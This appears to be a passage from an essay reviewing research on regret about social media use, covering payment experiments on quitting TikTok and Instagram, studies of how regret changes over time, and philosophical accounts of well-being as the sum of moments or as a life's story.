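In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) used payments to study a similar question in an experiment with American college students. They first asked users of TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks. They told the students that a computer would draw an amount and that one student from their university might be offered it, but only if that student had already accepted a lower amount.

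This rule gives people a reason to be truthful. Suppose a student would actually want at least $50. If she claims to need $90 and the computer draws $70, she gets no offer and misses a deal she would have liked. If she claims to need only $10, because she doesn't want to seem attached to the app, and the computer draws $30, she gets an offer she would rather not accept. The penalty for understating the amount is mild, however, because participants could go back to the app at any time and give up the payment.

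Bursztyn and colleagues then told the students about a possible study on a much larger scale and asked two more questions. They asked how much money students would need to leave the app if all participating students at their university were also offered money to leave. They also asked whether students would prefer all participants, themselves included, to deactivate their accounts or keep them. Students who preferred deactivation were then asked if they would still choose it over receiving a sum of money for keeping things as they were, so "paying" for deactivation meant giving up money they might have received. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper with newer figures, gives these averages for people who used the apps.

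| Four weeks without the app | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Need $55 | Need $47 |
| Leaving when the others also have a paid offer to leave | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| Everybody taking part leaves | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average user wanted to be paid to quit the app alone but would pay for everybody to quit together. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's presence on their campus. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, even though they would prefer that it not exist.

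A little notation shows what the trap consists of. Let $u(1,X)$ be how well off a person is when she uses the app and a share $X$ of other people do too, let $u(0,X)$ be how well off she is when only the others use it, and let a world without the app count as zero. The payment she needs to leave alone is then $u(1,X) - u(0,X)$, and the amount she would pay for everybody to leave is $-u(1,X)$. If the campus stands in for the whole world, the TikTok averages give

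$$u(1,X) = -24, \qquad u(0,X) = -24 - 55 = -79.$$

The average user would be $24 worse off on TikTok than in a world without it, but $79 worse off if she were the only one to leave. Students also have friends outside the campus, and some would have kept using the app, so Bursztyn and colleagues think the experiment understates how much people would like the apps to disappear.

These results explain why people stay on the apps better than why they want them gone. Among users who wished their app away, the most common main reason for continuing to use it was fear of missing out, given by 40 per cent on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram. That fear accounts for the −79, the loss from being the only one outside. It doesn't obviously account for the −24, since a person who uses TikTok is not missing what happens there. Something about using it must make her worse off than she would be if the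 app were gone. That could be the time it takes, unflattering comparisons with others, or a worry that persists even while she scrolls. The choices don't show which.

Wasted time cannot be the whole explanation, however. Someone who minded only the lost hours could quit while others stayed, and wouldn't need $55 to do it, unless she doubted her self-control. About nine in ten users did want money to quit alone. The first question could not record negative values, so it didn't distinguish people who would have paid to be locked out of their accounts from people who asked for nothing. But those who would have paid make up at most about a tenth of the sample. Other people therefore affect most users' choices mainly through what they do online, and much less clearly through what they think of time spent there.

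The experiment also allows a rough check on insincere answers, because the researchers asked the students, with no money at stake, whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform. If people condemned the apps mainly for show, they should do so more often in answer to this question than to the paid ones. Among Instagram users, 57 per cent said they would prefer a world without the app, and 46 per cent put a negative value on it in the paid questions. Among TikTok users, the figures were 33 and 60 per cent. Neither difference measures social desirability exactly, because a world without TikTok is a much bigger change than four weeks without it on campus. But the results don't suggest that people generally exaggerate, and students who said they wanted an app gone also tended to be willing to pay more to remove it.

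There are several reasons to treat the amounts with caution.

- Many users declined to take part. In the 2023 version, 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed, and people often gave privacy or not wanting to be cut off as their reason for refusing. If those who refused valued the apps more, the averages are too negative. Among those who refused the Instagram study, 39 per cent said that they would prefer a world without Instagram, fewer than among the users who took part.
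- The question about everybody leaving would have had consequences only if the researchers had recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university. On average, participants thought there was about a 45 per cent chance that the large Instagram study would happen. Those who thought it more likely put an even more negative value on the app, which suggests that the low odds didn't produce the result.
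- The researchers had promised to pay the other students what they required to leave. A generous participant might have voted for everybody to leave so that her classmates would get the money.

The last of these is less of a worry because Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps. Participants could have been just as generous there, but they put a large positive value on keeping the apps, and only 5 per cent said they would prefer a world without them. The researchers ran this comparison to check that the results for TikTok and Instagram did not come from a general dislike of digital products, technology companies or other people being on their phones.

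The comparison with maps is a weaker test of the belief that screens waste time, because hardly anyone thinks that maps do. A puzzle game that people play alone would be a better comparison, since it is known as a waste of time but people miss little by not playing it. If students would pay to have everybody's puzzle games switched off for a month, disapproval alone would be enough to make people wish an app away. If they would not, there would be a stronger case that the wish comes from fear of missing out and other social pressures.

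## Does regret grow, fade or reverse with time?

The student judged her evening three times after it ended, but the question was different each time, so her answers cannot show whether her regret grew or faded. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same question after different delays, and few seem to have done so for feeds, videos or games. Most of the evidence comes from studies of desserts, cigarettes, meals and holidays.

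### The first two days

Three studies in Chun, Park and Thomas's *Cold Anticipated Regret versus Hot Experienced Regret* (2019) suggest that people feel more regret when they are about to eat something unhealthy and imagine regretting it than when they have just finished. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 151 people at which of these two moments someone feels more regret, 73 per cent said when she has just finished and only 5 per cent said beforehand.

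In one study, waiters at a restaurant in Ithaca, New York, handed out a questionnaire with the menu on half the days and with the bill on the other half. Guests who got it before lunch rated how much they would regret eating from the dessert buffet, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Guests who got it afterwards rated how much they regretted having done so. Dieters' ratings averaged 4.3 before lunch and 2.5 after, while other guests' averaged 2.3 and 1.8.

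This comparison is not quite fair, because guests who skipped dessert could rate their regret beforehand but not afterwards, and those who expected the most regret were presumably the likeliest to skip it. Suppose that a share $s$ of the dieters skipped dessert and would all have predicted the maximum of 7, while the others predicted exactly the 2.5 that they went on to feel. Then

$$7s + 2.5\,(1-s) = 4.3,$$

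which gives $s = 0.4$. Of all the guests asked after the meal, 26 per cent had skipped dessert. The share may have been higher among dieters, but even at 40 per cent it would explain the whole gap only if every one of them had expected the worst.

The second study removed the problem by questioning only smokers. Research assistants at Cornell University approached 71 people who had just put out a cigarette. They asked half how much they regretted it and the other half how much they would regret the next one. Among smokers with a strong wish to quit, expected regret was 5.1 and actual regret 3.1. Among those with a weak wish to quit, expected regret was 3.4 and actual regret 2.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

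Only the third study looked at regret after a delay. Chun and colleagues recruited 302 smokers online and asked half about their next cigarette and half about their last one, smoked up to 48 hours earlier. The table gives their estimates of average regret.

| Smokers | Next cigarette | Last cigarette, up to an hour ago | Last cigarette, more than an hour ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong wish to quit | 5.05 | 4.15 | 5.03 |
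| Weak wish to quit | 2.30 | 2.27 | 2.69 |

Chun and colleagues suggest that regret dips because people make excuses to themselves. Someone who has just broken her own rule feels uncomfortable and can't undo what she did, so she justifies it. Beforehand, or well afterwards, she can calmly compare the act with what she wanted. People with a strong wish to change have the most to excuse, so their regret dips furthest. Satisfaction ratings showed no such dip, so lingering pleasure is probably not the reason. But the researchers measured neither discomfort nor excuses, so the explanation is unconfirmed.

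The evidence in the right-hand column is the weakest. The smokers chose when to smoke, so someone who had gone a day without a cigarette may have been trying to quit and regretted the last one for that reason. The results held up when the researchers allowed for how often people smoked. But they compared both groups of past cigarettes with the next cigarette, and did not test directly whether regret was higher after a delay than within the hour. They did not question the restaurant guests again, so there is no evidence that regret about dessert grew by the evening.

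If the dip does occur with phones, questions asked as a session ends would understate regret, especially among people trying to cut down. This would affect the ratings that Ahmed and colleagues and Cho and colleagues collected straight after use more than those that Guo and colleagues collected in the evening. But regret over scrolling could start later than regret over smoking, because a smoker knows at once that she has had a cigarette, whereas someone on a feed may not know how long she has been there. One student whom Türkkan and Yücel interviewed said that she feels guilty when she notices her screen time going up, so her regret may start when she sees the figure, whether that is a minute or a day after the session.

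### A week of meals, remembered twice

Meals, like evenings online, are frequent, ordinary and mostly pleasant. In *Memorable meals* (Villinger, Wahl and colleagues, 2021), 103 people, nearly all students at the University of Konstanz in Germany, recorded everything they ate for eight days. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they enjoyed each meal or snack, how pleased they were with it and how tasty it was. They answered the same questions about the eight days as a whole when the recording ended, and again four weeks later. The average rating was 80.4 in the moment, 75.4 at the end of the recording and 79.3 after four weeks.

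The individual answers suggest that the average recovered because people's errors came to cancel out, not because their memories became more accurate. At the end of the recording, 74 people remembered their meals as less enjoyable than they had rated them, by 9.1 points on average, and 29 remembered them as more enjoyable, by 5.2 points. Four weeks later, 51 people were too low by an average of 9.6 points and 52 were too high by an average of 7.2. Ignoring direction, the typical error was about 8 points both times.

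It is unclear why they did. Villinger and colleagues suggest that the hundred or so meals people ate in the following weeks interfered with their memory of the earlier ones. Yet the worst meal of the eight days predicted the remembered rating about as well after four weeks as it had at first, while the best and last meals had no reliable influence at either time. The results also do not fit well with the idea, drawn from research on beliefs and feelings, that people fell back on their general opinion of food as the details faded. The general rating they gave before the study should then have predicted their memories better over time, but it explained 24 per cent of the variation at first and 19 per cent four weeks later. Another possibility is that people who had just logged some 27 meals on a phone were tired of the task and rated everything lower.

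The study measured how much students remembered enjoying their food, not whether they regretted what they ate. It is therefore relevant to how people might remember a week of evenings online, but not to whether they would think the time wasted. The influence of the worst meal may be the finding least likely to apply to time online. Villinger and colleagues think bad food could matter so much because it can be dangerous, which is hardly true of a bad video.

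### Over years, guilt fades and missed pleasures grow

People can also regret having resisted temptation. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz use "hyperopia" (farsightedness) for the habit of choosing work, thrift and healthy food so consistently that one misses out on life. They propose that guilt about indulging fades with time, while regret about missed pleasures grows. The guilt depends on rules such as "work comes first", which matter less to people looking back from a distance. Missing a pleasure seems harmless at first because people expect other parties and other summers, but years later they can see how many they missed and that some could not be repeated.

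To test this, the researchers asked 63 travellers and park visitors to recall an occasion when they had to choose between work and pleasure. Each person was randomly assigned to recall an occasion from either the past week or at least five years ago, and one on which they had chosen either work or pleasure. All ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| | Last week | Five or more years ago |
|---|---|---|
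| Chose pleasure: regret | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Chose pleasure: guilt | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Chose work: regret | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Chose work: feeling of missing out | 2.9 | 4.3 |

There were only about 16 people in each group. They also picked their own examples, which is a serious weakness because a choice that someone still remembers after five years is unlikely to be typical. People are probably more likely to remember working through a sister's wedding than through an ordinary party. The growing regret about work could therefore reflect which choices people remember, even if regret about any given choice stayed the same.

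A study of college winter breaks largely avoids this problem, since every student has them. A week after the break, Keinan and Kivetz asked 69 students about either that break or the one a year earlier. The students rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with three statements like "I should have traveled more" and three like "I should have studied more". The average for the enjoyment statements minus the average for the duty statements was −0.5 for the recent break and +0.7 for the earlier one, meaning that students more strongly regretted neglecting their duties in the recent break and missing out on enjoyment in the earlier one. Twenty-four alumni, recruited at a reunion 40 years after graduating, leaned still further towards wishing they had enjoyed their college breaks more.

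These students had good reason to feel guilty a week after the break, when a new term was starting and any work they had put off was still undone. A year later they knew how the term had gone. If nothing terrible had happened, their guilt may have faded because they had learned that the damage was small. In that case, their later judgment would be better informed. The alumni knew even more, but they belonged to another generation, and people who attend a reunion may be unusually fond of their student days.

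Keinan and Kivetz limit their claim that guilt fades to everyday choices between something pleasant and something worthy. They expect long-time smokers who fall ill and compulsive shoppers who run up extreme debts to go on regretting what they did.

### Do the short and long results conflict?

Regret about smoking seemed to increase after the first hour, while regret about choosing pleasure over work declined over the years. These findings are compatible because they cover different periods. The oldest cigarette in the online study was two days old, and the most recent real choices between work and pleasure were from the past week. Suppose that guilt about an evening starts at $G$ and fades slowly, while excuses at first hide a share $d$ of it and wear off quickly. Regret after time $t$ would then be

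$$R(t) = G\,e^{-t/a}\,\big(1 - d\,e^{-t/b}\big),$$

where $a$ is several years and $b$ several hours. With invented values of $G = 5$, $d = 0.4$, $a$ = 5 years and $b$ = 6 hours, regret would be 3 when the session ends, 5 the next day and 1.8 after five years.

Nobody has traced this curve in a single group of people, so connecting the rise to the fall is partly an assumption. The evidence for the rise comes from smokers, whom Keinan and Kivetz regard as a possible exception to the fall. The evidence for the fall comes from choices that people made once, such as whether to join a celebration, while an evening of scrolling is usually one of hundreds. Hardly anyone could recall a particular evening of scrolling five years later, so people would be judging the habit as a whole.

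How regret about media use changes over the years probably also depends on what the person gave up. If a student scrolled instead of writing an essay, her guilt should fade once she hands the essay in. But an evening spent scrolling instead of going out with friends might seem more of a loss as she gets older, because she gave up a larger pleasure for a smaller one. Keinan and Kivetz only compared indulgences with virtuous alternatives, so they did not study choices between two pleasures. Their finding therefore gives no reason to expect that people will one day wish they had scrolled more.

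Thinking about regret can also change behaviour, and the effect depends on the time frame. Keinan and Kivetz report that people who thought about short-term regret were more likely to choose the virtuous option, while those who thought about long-term regret were more likely to choose the indulgent one. An app prompt about regret tomorrow might therefore persuade someone to stop, while a prompt about regret in ten years might not.

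### What young adults regret about their teens

One study did ask people about their social media use years later. Eoin Whelan of the University of Galway ran it to check claims Jonathan Haidt made in 2024. The psychologist Chris Ferguson summarises it in a commentary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do teens regret their social media use?* Whelan asked 389 people aged 20 to 24, all of whom had used social media as teenagers, to rate 20 possible regrets about those years on a seven-point scale. Spending too much time on social media ranked 13th. The top five were not sticking up for oneself, being too self-conscious, not documenting memories, not learning practical skills and not getting help with mental health.

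Regret about time on social media ranked 11th among women and 13th among men, a difference Ferguson estimates to be very small. It did not predict people's current life satisfaction. Of the 20 regrets, only those about not working harder at school and not exercising went with lower satisfaction, while regrets about socialising with friends went with higher satisfaction. Whelan concludes that time on social media is not among young adults' strongest regrets, and Ferguson suspects that the regret has more to do with current panics than with anything important in people's lives.

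The ranking gives Whelan's conclusion some support. It also helps in interpreting the Harris Poll's figures, because people who regret something when asked about it alone may regret a dozen other things more. But the rank depends on what else is on the list and doesn't show how strong the regret is. If all 20 averages lay between 4 and 5, the item ranked 13th would still be a substantial regret.

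The entries also overlap, because several of the other regrets are about better uses of a teenager's time, such as exercising or learning practical skills. Someone who spent her evenings on Instagram instead of learning to cook may regret not being able to cook and give little thought to Instagram. Her lost hours would then count towards the fourth-ranked regret.

A low rank is also compatible with harm that people don't notice. A young man who slept badly for years because he was on his phone until two in the morning may blame his poor marks on laziness. A teenager whose friends were all online may see nothing to regret because she has little idea what her life would have been like otherwise. Conversely, people who have often heard that social media ruined their generation may regret using it even if it did them no harm.

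The missing link with life satisfaction does not settle much either. A study of 389 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.14, or about 0.2 within one sex if the sample was evenly split, so Whelan could easily have missed a weak relation. If he tested all 20 regrets together, the calculation would also have removed any effect that social media had through missed exercise or neglected schoolwork. Regrets about socialising were positively related to life satisfaction, so people who regret something are not always worse off, and some may simply expect more of their lives.

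The passage of time could also have lowered social media's rank among regrets. People in their early twenties are looking back over one to ten years, and four of their top five regrets are about things they failed to do. Keinan and Kivetz would predict roughly this, because guilt about too much enjoyment should have faded while missed opportunities still hurt. The same people might have ranked time on social media much higher if they had been asked at 16, the morning after a late night.

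Researchers therefore have to look for harm by other means. University of Galway's *Impact of social media on teens may be less than widely assumed* describes another analysis led by Whelan, which used surveys of teenagers. Time on social media was linked to a range of health outcomes but mattered relatively little compared with other social and environmental factors. A chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) examines whether the spread of social media was a major cause of the decline in adolescents' mental health in many Western countries during the 2010s. People's regrets are poor evidence on that question, since hardly anyone can tell from their own life what caused a change in the whole population.

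People who look back after several years have also changed in the meantime. *A Double‐Edged Sword Perspective on Young Australians' Use of Social Media*, a review, includes research on 446 Australians who were 24 to 25 in 2013 and 29 to 30 in 2018. Over those years, they increasingly complained that social media wasted their time and led them to procrastinate. They were describing their current use, so memory had little to do with it. They were presumably busier by 2018, and public opinion of social media may have worsened. A 30-year-old who judges her teenage evenings online by her newer standards could regret them more than she did at the time, even if she remembers them perfectly.

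### The mood at the time of asking

Mood can affect how people judge their time online, however long afterwards they are asked. Brimmel, Kurten and colleagues (2026), in *The Interrelationships Between Adolescents' Online Affective Perceptions and Momentary Affect*, repeatedly asked 116 adolescents, with an average age of 15.6 and four-fifths of them girls, how they felt and how they perceived their social media use. The teenagers tended to see their chatting and viewing positively when they felt good and negatively when they felt bad. Social media use also influenced mood, and this link was generally stronger than the one from mood to perceptions of use.

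This is direct evidence about media, but it comes from a small sample of one age group and concerns perceptions of recent use, not regret. It suggests that a bad mood makes an evening online look somewhat worse, but that researchers would be wrong to dismiss complaints about social media as mere bad moods, because use seems to affect mood more than mood affects how people see their use.

Regret reported right after a session is hard to interpret because two biases may push it in opposite directions. The Facebook study by Kross and colleagues suggests that people may feel low after a long session. If low mood makes them judge the session more harshly, it would raise their regret, whereas the excuses that Chun and colleagues describe would lower it. Moderate regret at that point could therefore mean that both effects were at work or that neither was.

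Mood matters less when it varies at random, because good and bad moods roughly cancel out over many sessions. It matters more when it depends on when or where people are asked. People who rate their regret at eight every evening may often be tired, and alumni at a reunion are likely to feel nostalgic, which makes the parties they missed seem more important. To separate mood from delay, researchers could randomly assign each person to be asked an hour, a day or a month after a session, and have them rate their current mood just before rating the session.

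## Is regret or enjoyment the better guide to a person's interests?

The student in the example enjoyed most of her hundred minutes on Instagram but later agreed that such time is mostly a waste. Both reports could be honest and accurate, so a better memory would not settle whether the evening was good for her. That depends on what is in a person's interests. Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it, and they disagree about whether it depends only on how good each moment is or also on how the moments fit together.

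### The case for counting moments

*Objective happiness* (Kahneman, 1999) defines a person's objective happiness over a period as the average of her instant utility during it. The ratings of instant utility are subjective, and only the rule for combining them is objective. The definition excludes the person's later judgment of the period, because judgments based on an experience's peak and end can lead to what Kahneman calls "absurd preferences".

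Kahneman and Riis distinguish two selves. The experiencing self lives through each moment, which lasts up to about three seconds, so a waking day contains some 20,000 of them. The remembering self evaluates the past and makes decisions. People forget almost all of these moments, so they judge their lives from the few they remember. In Kahneman and Riis's example, a music lover listens happily to a long symphony until a scratch on the disk makes a shocking noise near the end. He may say that the noise ruined the whole experience, but it ruined only his memory of it, because he had already enjoyed half an hour of music. On this view, ten dull minutes at the end of a session on a feed do not cancel the enjoyment that came before.

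Kahneman and Riis defend adding up momentary experiences against the common view that their order matters. They argue that the order of events matters because it changes how the events feel. Tennis is less enjoyable straight after a rich lunch, and a momentary rating of the tennis would show this. Once the feeling at every moment is fixed, they see no reason to care about its order. They give the example of a 60-year-old woman who was much happier in either her thirties or her forties, and find no compelling reason to think her life better or worse depending on which decade it was.

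Judging a person's interests moment by moment does not have to mean counting only pleasure. Kahneman and Riis point out that people know when they are absorbed in something and when they are killing time, and that they much prefer to be absorbed. A rating made during a session online could therefore detect some kinds of waste. They suggest asking, for example, whether a person is impatient for her current situation to end or would like it to continue. When 1,018 working women in Texas reconstructed a day, they reported at least some impatience 55 per cent of the time.

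Asking people whether they want to continue or stop an activity is an imperfect measure of how they feel, according to Kahneman and Riis, because the answer also depends on what they expect to do next. This makes it useful for identifying wasted time. Someone who wants to stop watching videos because she would rather phone a friend is already comparing the videos with another use of her time.

### What only looking back can show

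In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) argues that a good life is more than a sum of good moments. He describes two lives in which every moment of one matches an equally good moment of the other, so the sums are equal. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better, and even those who disagree to find that view reasonable, although adding up the moments would make the two lives equally good.

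Someone who measures a life by adding up the well-being in each moment could reply that people who prefer the improving life are assuming, without saying so, that the joys and miseries of adulthood are more intense than those of childhood. Velleman doubts this, because people don't usually think that the best retirement is better than the best childhood. He also points out that if well-being simply added up, a happy childhood would put a person permanently ahead, yet nobody who has read the first chapters of a biography thinks that its subject is already "fifteen years to the good".

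Velleman argues that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. A politician may struggle for years and then either win high office or win the lottery and retire. Both endings could make him equally happy, but only the election makes the struggle worthwhile. In another example, ten bad years of marriage lead either to a happy remarriage or to happiness with the same partner. Velleman assumes that each day feels equally good in both versions, but he still thinks that only the second redeems the bad years.

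The value of time online could depend on what happens later. Suppose a student spends three years of evenings on video games. In one version of her life she uses what she learned to become a game designer, and in the other she forgets the games and becomes an equally contented baker. On Velleman's view, her evenings may have contributed more to the first life than to the second, though they felt the same. No rating she made at the time could have recorded the difference.

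Velleman's argument is a reason to take later judgments seriously, but not to treat them as decisive. It concerns the value of a life, and a person can be mistaken about her own story just as she can be mistaken about her past feelings. Stories also take time to develop, so the argument applies more to a year of evenings than to a single evening.

Velleman also argues that a person's present interests matter apart from the value of her life as a whole. She can ignore what is good for her finances if it is bad for her overall, but she cannot set aside the present in the same way, because people live one moment at a time, and what is good for her now really is good for her. He concludes that self-interest has two parts, the good of the moment and the good of the whole life, and that neither necessarily overrides the other. If he is right, the student's laughter was good for her even if the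 evening turns out to have harmed some larger part of her life.

Other philosophers reject the idea that a life's story has value of its own. Kraut, in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, argues that people should add the good and subtract the bad, and that the story matters only when it affects experience. *A new well-being atomism* (2022) defends the view that a life's value depends solely on the value of each of its moments. Rosati (2010), in *Narrative and Personal Good*, doubts that story-like connections between events make a life better, though she suspects that the stories people tell about themselves affect their good in some way. But according to Dorsey (2015), many philosophers find the preference for lives that improve over time so plausible that they treat it as decisive against simply adding up the good and bad.

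Velleman disagrees with Kahneman and Riis less than he seems to. He does not think that goods count for more merely because they come late. If a politician knew only that he could have ten successful years in either his thirties or his fifties, Velleman suspects he would be indifferent, much as Kahneman and Riis are about the woman's two decades. They disagree about whether a life is better when efforts pay off, even if no moment feels better as a result. Few evenings online would separate the two views, since people whose efforts pay off usually feel better for it. Adding up how good each moment feels can also count the guitar playing that a student misses by watching videos instead of practising, provided that the sum covers enough years.

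### Kahneman's second thoughts

In their 2005 chapter, Kahneman and Riis withdraw Kahneman's earlier claim that people's evaluations of their lives are simply flawed indicators of objective happiness. They say that memory and evaluation matter in themselves, because they influence decisions and because people care deeply about the story of their lives. They still reject relying only on later judgments, and recommend measuring both those judgments and people's experience as it happens. They offer no general answer to what well-being is when the two conflict.

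If people in one country are cheerful all day but call their lives unsatisfactory because their culture discourages boasting or encourages grumbling, Kahneman and Riis would go by how the days felt. They use health to illustrate the risk of relying on people's overall judgments. Across 18 wealthy Western countries, people's ratings of their own health had no relation to life expectancy (a correlation of −0.03). The French rated their health much lower than Americans rated theirs, yet lived three years longer.

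Some general complaints about screens may repeat what other people say. If a person calls social media a waste of time mainly because everyone around her does, but she enjoys each evening she spends on it, Kahneman and Riis's reasoning favours her ratings of those evenings over her general opinion. The reasoning is harder to apply if that opinion also makes her enjoy the evenings less, because her ratings in the moment then reflect the culture too.

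Kahneman and Riis think that, in politics within one country, variations in how satisfied people are could matter much more than variations in how they feel from day to day, because social movements begin when dissatisfied people agree on what is wrong and what to change. Many of the students who used Instagram and would have paid to have everybody leave it seem to have had this kind of complaint. Ratings of how each of them felt while scrolling would not have revealed it, because they objected to an app that they could not escape alone.

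### Sessions A and B with something better to do

The two video sessions described earlier show how a person can be right to look back on a session unfavourably even if she misremembers it. Session B was session A plus three milder five-minute blocks, rated 6, 4 and 2, so it had the higher total, 32 to 20. But the comparison did not include what else the viewer could have done in those fifteen minutes.

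Suppose she could have played the piano instead, which she would have enjoyed at 5 per block. If she stopped after session A and played for three blocks, her total enjoyment would be 20 + 15 = 35, compared with 32 if she stayed for session B. The table shows the total for every stopping point, both with the piano as the best alternative and with a dull magazine worth 1 per block.

| Stops watching after | Videos alone | Videos, then piano | Videos, then magazine | Peak-end score of the videos |
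|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 | 30 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 10 minutes | 13 | 33 | 17 | 8.0 |
| 15 minutes (session A) | 20 | 35 | 23 | 7.5 |
| 20 minutes | 26 | 36 | 28 | 7.0 |
| 25 minutes | 30 | 35 | 31 | 6.0 |
| 30 minutes (session B) | 32 | 32 | 32 | 5.0 |

If the piano was available, a viewer whose memory follows the peak-end rule is right to think less of session B. But her memory is right by luck. Session B was the worse choice because its last three blocks gave her 12 points when the piano would have given her 15. If $b$ is the value of the alternative per block, staying is the better choice only when

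$$u_4 + u_5 + u_6 > 3b,$$

which here means that $b$ is less than 4. The peak-end score contains no $b$. The peak was 8 in both sessions, so the rule favours session A merely because a 7 is better than a 2 as an ending. With only the magazine to turn to, her memory would condemn session B just as harshly, and it would be wrong, since leaving after session A would have cost her 9 points.

Enjoyment alone misleads her in the other direction. Every block was pleasant, so if she stopped only when the videos were no longer pleasant, she would watch for the whole half hour. With the piano available, it was best to stop after 20 minutes, when the next block of videos would be worth less than 5 points. She would have lost 3 points by stopping after 10 minutes, when the peak-end score was best, and 4 by staying to the end. With only the magazine available, staying to the end was best, and stopping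 after 10 minutes would have left her 15 points worse off.

People judge both remembered enjoyment and regret after an online session, but regret also involves comparing the session with something else. Regret can be a better guide to a person's interests than momentary enjoyment if she has a realistic idea of what she would otherwise have done.

### Do people forget what else they could do?

Shopping experiments suggest that people often don't think of alternatives unless reminded of them. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) describes the original experiment by Frederick and colleagues, in which participants imagined that they could buy a DVD for $14.99 and 75 per cent said they would. When the option not to buy included a reminder that they could keep the money for other purchases, the share fell to 55 per cent. The reminder contained no new information, so it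 should have made no difference to people who had already thought of other uses for the money.

Maguire and colleagues pooled 39 experiments of this kind, with 12,093 participants, and found a smaller effect. The reminder multiplied the odds of turning the offer down by about 1.48. If 60 people in 100 would buy without the reminder, about 50 would buy with it. Small studies with large effects were overrepresented, mostly because of the original experiments. Without those experiments, the multiplier was 1.34, so about 53 in 100 would buy with the reminder. The effect is probably real, but most people make the same choice with or without the reminder.

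These experiments differ greatly from an evening online. Nearly all the choices were hypothetical, and more than half concerned consumer goods. Only four of the twelve articles, three of them unpublished, included choices about time. In those four, the reminder changed the share of people choosing an option by under 2 to nearly 20 percentage points. Feeds might lead people to neglect alternatives more than shops do, because each new video starts without the viewer having to consider whether to do something else. But a student with an essay due the next morning may think about it all evening and need no reminder.

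People can also overestimate the alternative. Maguire and colleagues mention Weiss and Kivetz's argument that people who choose under external constraints may exaggerate the benefits of what they give up. A student who stays in with a cold and watches videos may imagine a perfect party, although the party was dull and she would have gone home early. If people neglect alternatives during a session and exaggerate them the next day, judging the evening by enjoyment would overrate it and judging it by regret would underrate it.

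The experiments compare people with and without a reminder at the moment of choice. They do not ask anyone to judge the choice later, so they do not show that people judge alternatives better afterwards. Someone who does not think of playing the piano while watching videos may not think of it the next morning either, and will then judge the session by how she remembers it. Regret is linked to spending longer than intended, which is some evidence that people at least compare a session with their plans.

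### Is guilt a sign of a cost or the cost itself?

Some people feel they are wasting time while they are still online. Experience-sampling studies have linked mindless scrolling to conflict with a person's other goals, to guilt and to slightly lower well-being. Scrolling could be getting in the way of something important, with guilt being how people notice. Or the guilt itself could be making them feel worse, whether or not they had anything better to do.

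Suppose that watching videos is worth 2 points a minute to a student if she feels no guilt and 1 point if she does, so that an hour gives her 120 points or 60. If nothing else she could do that evening is worth more than 1 point a minute, her guilt is mistaken and loses her 60 points. Now suppose that she has an essay to write, and that working on it is worth 3 points a minute once she counts its later benefits. Watching videos for the hour without guilt leaves her 60 points worse off than working on the essay, and watching with guilt leaves her 120 points worse off. If guilt makes her stop after ten minutes and work on the essay for the other fifty, she gets 10 + 150 = 160 points, only 20 fewer than if she had worked for the whole hour. Guilt therefore helps her when it is accurate and she acts on it, and otherwise makes her evening worse.

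Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking people about guilt on evenings with and without other obligations. Guilt that disappears on free evenings is probably a response to real conflicts, while guilt that persists probably comes from a belief about screens. The cat-video experiments described earlier suggest that such a belief can reduce enjoyment by itself, but they are not direct evidence about guilt.

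Guilt can also be counted twice. The student's enjoyment rating for each minute is already one point lower because she feels guilty. If a researcher then subtracts a later regret rating from her total enjoyment, and that regret is partly the memory of feeling guilty, she loses points for the same guilt again. The unwritten essay is a separate loss, which belongs in the calculation even if she never felt guilty.

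### Why people's choices don't settle it

People seem to act on remembered enjoyment, which might suggest that it matters more to them than enjoyment at the time. Kahneman and Riis describe a study by Wirtz and others (2003) of students' spring break vacations. The enjoyment students recalled differed substantially from what they had reported during the trip, and only the recalled enjoyment predicted whether they wanted to repeat the vacation.

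Memory would predict people's choices even if it were a poor guide to their interests, because a person deciding whether to repeat a trip can only consult her past feelings through memory. Suppose that a beach trip felt like a 7 and she remembers it as a 5, while a city trip felt like a 5 and she remembers it as a 6. She will choose the city. Her memory predicts her choice perfectly, but it leads her to the trip she enjoyed less, by 2 points. Accurate memories would predict her choice just as well. The strength of the prediction therefore shows how much she relies on memory, not whether she is wise to do so. In the cold-water experiment, for example, the students' choices closely followed their memories, and most of them chose the trial with more pain.

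The vacation study does not show that the students were wrong to trust their memories either. A trip may be worth repeating because of a friendship that began on it, and ratings of each moment might not capture that. Better evidence would come from showing people both their momentary and recalled ratings before they choose. If they still went by the recalled rating, they would be endorsing it knowing how the trip had felt.

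### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide what to do by imagining how they will look back on it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, gives an example similar to choosing whether to spend an evening online. She was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a movie, and concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day if she had. The same form of argument can also support choices that seem plainly bad, though it looks sound here.

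Harman considers a fourteen-year-old who is deciding whether to have a child. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad she did, so by the same argument she should have the child now. Harman thinks this conclusion is wrong, although the girl's later gladness would be reasonable. Harman examines a principle that would justify the argument. According to this principle, a person should already prefer something if she reasonably expects that she will reasonably prefer it in the future and will be no worse placed to judge then than she is now.

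Harman rejects this principle because what it is reasonable to prefer can change when a person's attachments change. The mother can reasonably prefer the life in which her child exists because she loves the child. Before she conceives, there is no child to love, and she can see that her life would go much better if she waited. Gladness is good evidence for a choice when the person is glad because the choice was best in the ways they should care about, but poor evidence when the gladness comes from an attachment the choice created.

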